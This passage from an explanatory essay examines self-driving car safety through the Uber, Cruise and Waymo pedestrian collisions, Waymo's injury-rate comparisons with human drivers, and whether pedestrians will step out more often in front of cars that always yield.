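The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's inattention. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least make the impact less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

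During the trip, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. If dangers arose independently of where she was looking, she would have been looking away during at least a third of them, so her supervision could have reduced the risk by a factor of three at most. Her inattention was predictable, because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the footage, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

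Waiting for the cars to drive more miles would have been a poor way to discover the operator's inattention, because an operator can be inattentive for months without consequences if her lapses don't coincide with a software failure. Checking the existing video would have revealed the habit within days.

### When the fallback causes harm

A fallback can also fail because its designers planned for a different kind of accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact.

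Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. If the chance of a second crash is 1 in 10,000 and it would cost $100,000, staying put has an expected cost of $10. If the chance that somebody is under the car is 1 in 10 million, and moving would do $5 million of harm to that person, pulling over has an expected cost of 50 cents. But the car had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer account for where she was. If that raises the chance that she is underneath to 1 in 10, pulling over has an expected cost of $500,000. The routine was reasonable on average but disastrous in this case, and the car's sensors should have distinguished it from a minor collision.

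Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the routine so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile test would have had at most about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Engineers could have found it much sooner by simulating a person under a stopped car, but only if someone had thought of that case.

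Asking a person for help does not always solve the problem. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The car waited for the answer, as a cautious design should, but the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

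Waymo's cars have also made mistakes in a familiar kind of scene, around school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by late January. Some occurred after Waymo had updated the software in 3,000 cars to fix the problem. In November, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

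### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, went round the front of it, and ran from behind a large SUV into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

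Waymo said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It added that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), according to a peer-reviewed model.

Waymo calls this imaginary driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", meaning the developing danger. The model estimates when the driver would respond, based on how quickly the scene departs from what she expected, and then simulates her braking or steering. Researchers can apply the model to a real crash by putting her in the car's place and leaving everything else unchanged.

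Waymo's comparison of 6 mph with 14 mph implies that its car started braking about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. If both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, the car travels the other 2 metres in about a quarter of a second. Reacting that much sooner is plausible for a computer with sensors on all sides. But people's reaction times can also vary by that much, so the 14 mph figure depends heavily on the model's estimate of when the driver responds.

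That estimate depends on what the driver expects. Someone who sees children getting out of cars may be ready to brake, and would be less surprised when one runs into the road. Peer review of the general model does not show whether Waymo chose suitable expectations for this street.

The comparison also takes the speed of 17 mph as given, whereas the regulator, NHTSA, is asking whether that speed was appropriate. NHTSA, which opened its investigation on 28 January, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The Pulse of NH's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026) reports that NHTSA wanted to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. The agency is also looking at how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near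 schools.

The car was within the speed limit. It was in a 25 mph school zone, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. With steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever speed it starts from. The highest speed from which the car could have stopped in the distance it had is therefore

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

At 15 mph, with the same reaction time and braking, the Waymo car would have stopped before reaching the point of contact. At the legal limit of 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at 19 mph or more. These figures are rough because Waymo gave rounded speeds, brakes take time to reach full force, and the girl would have been in a slightly different place when a slower car arrived.

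Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds about two seconds over 125 metres, which costs less than 2 cents if time is valued at 30 dollars an hour. If avoiding a minor injury is worth 40,000 dollars, the slower speed is worthwhile when the chance of such an injury is above about 1 in 2 million. The chance could easily be higher than that when children are running between queuing cars outside a school at drop-off time. However, William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones while many human drivers do not.

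By early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. Its findings may show whether the software accounted for the school, the time of day and the queue of cars when it set the car's speed.

### Injury rates compared with human drivers

Single collisions cannot show whether the cars are safer than people overall. Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison. It covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas, up to March 2026. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

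| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 6 | 81 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 9 | 56 | −84% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 6 | 38 | −84% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 13 | 340 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 73 | 139 | −48% |

The counts include every pedestrian injury crash, regardless of fault, so the Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the six. Six is a small number, but the difference from the expected 81 is too large to be due to chance. If the expected figure is exact, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 97% fewer crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports figures to the end of June, which again show a 93% reduction, or 86 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles. This implies a total of six or seven crashes.

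The expected figure is the weaker part of the comparison. Waymo derives it from police reports and estimates of local traffic, and weights areas of each city by how much its cars drive there. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes caused by human drivers are missing from police records, and raises the expected figure accordingly. Without that correction, the expected figure would fall from 81 to about 55, but the reduction would still be 89%. Even if Waymo's crashes were at the upper end of their interval, the expected figure would have to be too high by a factor of about six to account for the whole difference.

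Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many have older cars without automatic braking. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly demonstrates how well automatic emergency braking works. The prevented injuries would still count if the critics were right. But the figures cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than modern cars driven by attentive people. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

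Researchers outside Waymo have found a similar advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to Clubic, though in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of these services. Waymo's own earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles.

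None of this shows how often people step into the road, or whether the cars estimate that probability correctly. A car that assumed everyone would stay at the kerb could still hit fewer people than human drivers do, by seeing them sooner and braking faster. Its remaining collisions would mostly be ones that fast braking could not prevent. Six crashes are too few to look for that pattern.

### Deaths

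Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare pedestrian deaths separately. Roughly 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, over more than 3 trillion miles of driving, or about one death per 450 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have killed about 0.6 pedestrians over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a record of no pedestrian deaths would be unsurprising even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers.

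The fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show at 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that its pedestrian death rate is below the national one. It added 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would need another five years. A single death would extend the wait. Using the rate on city streets as the benchmark could shorten it, because that rate may be higher than the national average, which includes motorways. Any major software update could restart the count.

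Serious injuries give an earlier indication. Up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. But this category covers everyone on the road, including people in cars, so the same percentage may not apply to pedestrian deaths. A rare failure such as the one in San Francisco could add deaths without noticeably changing the number of ordinary injuries.

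Even a confirmed death may reveal little about a self-driving car's decisions. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the one death in federal reports of Waymo crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and then another car hit him and drove away.

### What caution costs in service

Injury statistics do not count the time lost to caution. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars blocked streets. KQED reports that the company temporarily suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

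The average number of requests is a poor guide to how many workers a fleet needs in such an event. Suppose 1,000 cars send requests for help within a few minutes, each request takes 30 seconds, and ten people are on duty. The last car waits 50 minutes, holding up the cars behind it and possibly an ambulance. If one stopped car delays 100 people by ten minutes each, the lost time is worth 500 dollars, as much as slowing down costs at 10,000 kerbs in the original example.

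Sudden braking can also cause collisions from behind. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Such collisions also make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The reports do not show how many involved unnecessary braking, and cars that stop normally at lights get hit from behind too. Waymo still had about half as many of these crashes as human drivers would have had, so any harm from excessive caution has not cancelled out the benefit.

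Uber's experience after Tempe is some evidence that its fear of false alarms was exaggerated. The company reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after it removed the one-second delay. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and a car has more time to interpret a scene at that speed than at 45 mph.

Operators can also avoid situations in which their cars perform badly. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. Stopping then would remove the risk from Waymo's cars, but some passengers would switch to human drivers, who injure more pedestrians per mile according to Waymo's figures. Whether children would be safer depends on how the cars compare with human drivers around school buses,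 which the overall rates do not show.

### Do people step out more when cars always yield?

A cautious car may also change how people behave. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2016) treated an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but both do worst if neither gives way. People usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If self-driving cars reliably yield, pedestrians lose this reason to wait. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could then cross with impunity, and that the resulting delays could make self-driving cars less attractive in cities.

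A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian time worth b, being hit would cost her H, and the car fails to yield with probability f. Crossing is better for her than waiting when

(1 − f) × b > f × H,

that is, when f is below b ÷ (b + H). If she saves ten seconds, worth about 8 cents, and values the harm at 5 million dollars, she should cross only if the car fails to yield less than once in 60 million encounters. Nobody would trust a human driver that far. A pedestrian who believed that a machine was that reliable would have no reason to wait, so the safer the car appears, the more often it has to stop.

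Recordings made before self-driving cars were common show how people at the kerb behave around human drivers. If self-driving cars become common and people learn that the cars yield, the same people will cross more often than a model trained on those recordings predicts. More recordings from the same period would not correct the error, because the cars' policy will have changed the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

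Injuries will not necessarily rise if more people cross in front of self-driving cars. Someone relying on the car to yield has seen it and will usually leave it room to stop, so she delays the passengers but does not count as a step-out. The danger comes from misjudgements. If people cross in front of the car on 1 pass in 100, and 1 in a million of those crossings leaves too little room, these alone produce step-outs at the break-even rate of 1 in 100 million passes. People may also mistake an ordinary car for a self-driving one, or expect a self-driving car to stop faster than its brakes allow.

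Early field experiments found little sign that pedestrians act more boldly around cars that appear driverless. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car looked empty, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most had no difficulty with it, except when it started to move into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) used a similar deception in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* and found no significant difference in the gaps people considered safe to cross.

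These experiments tested people's first reactions to an unfamiliar car, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about what people do after learning that it always yields. Virtual-reality experiments come somewhat closer. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2019), Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues had 30 people cross a virtual street in front of automated cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Driving style affected how much people trusted the cars, and trust was strongly correlated with behaviour such as where people looked, how close they came to the cars and how long they spent jaywalking. This supports one step in the argument, that the way a car drives can change how people cross. But nobody could be injured in the virtual street, and the experiment was too short to show whether habits would change over months. In a virtual-reality experiment by Yueyang Wang and colleagues,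 people also timed their crossing according to how a yielding car slowed down, so they may respond more to what a car does than to whether anyone is driving it.

The Tempe crash could be a case of misplaced trust, but the NTSB could not determine whether the pedestrian expected the car to brake for her, failed to see it, or misjudged its speed. It thought the drugs in her blood might explain her decision to cross, and nothing suggests she knew the car was automated.

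Waymo's low pedestrian injury rate suggests that any change in pedestrians' behaviour has not yet caused many injuries. It does not rule out frequent crossings that only delay passengers, because crash reports don't record those. Most pedestrians have also had little opportunity to learn how Waymo's cars behave. The company has about 4,000 cars in the United States, so outside a few neighbourhoods nearly every car that pedestrians meet still has a human driver. Waymo could test Millard-Ball's prediction with its existing recordings by checking whether people on its busiest streets cross in front of its cars more often each year, and whether they do the same with other cars.
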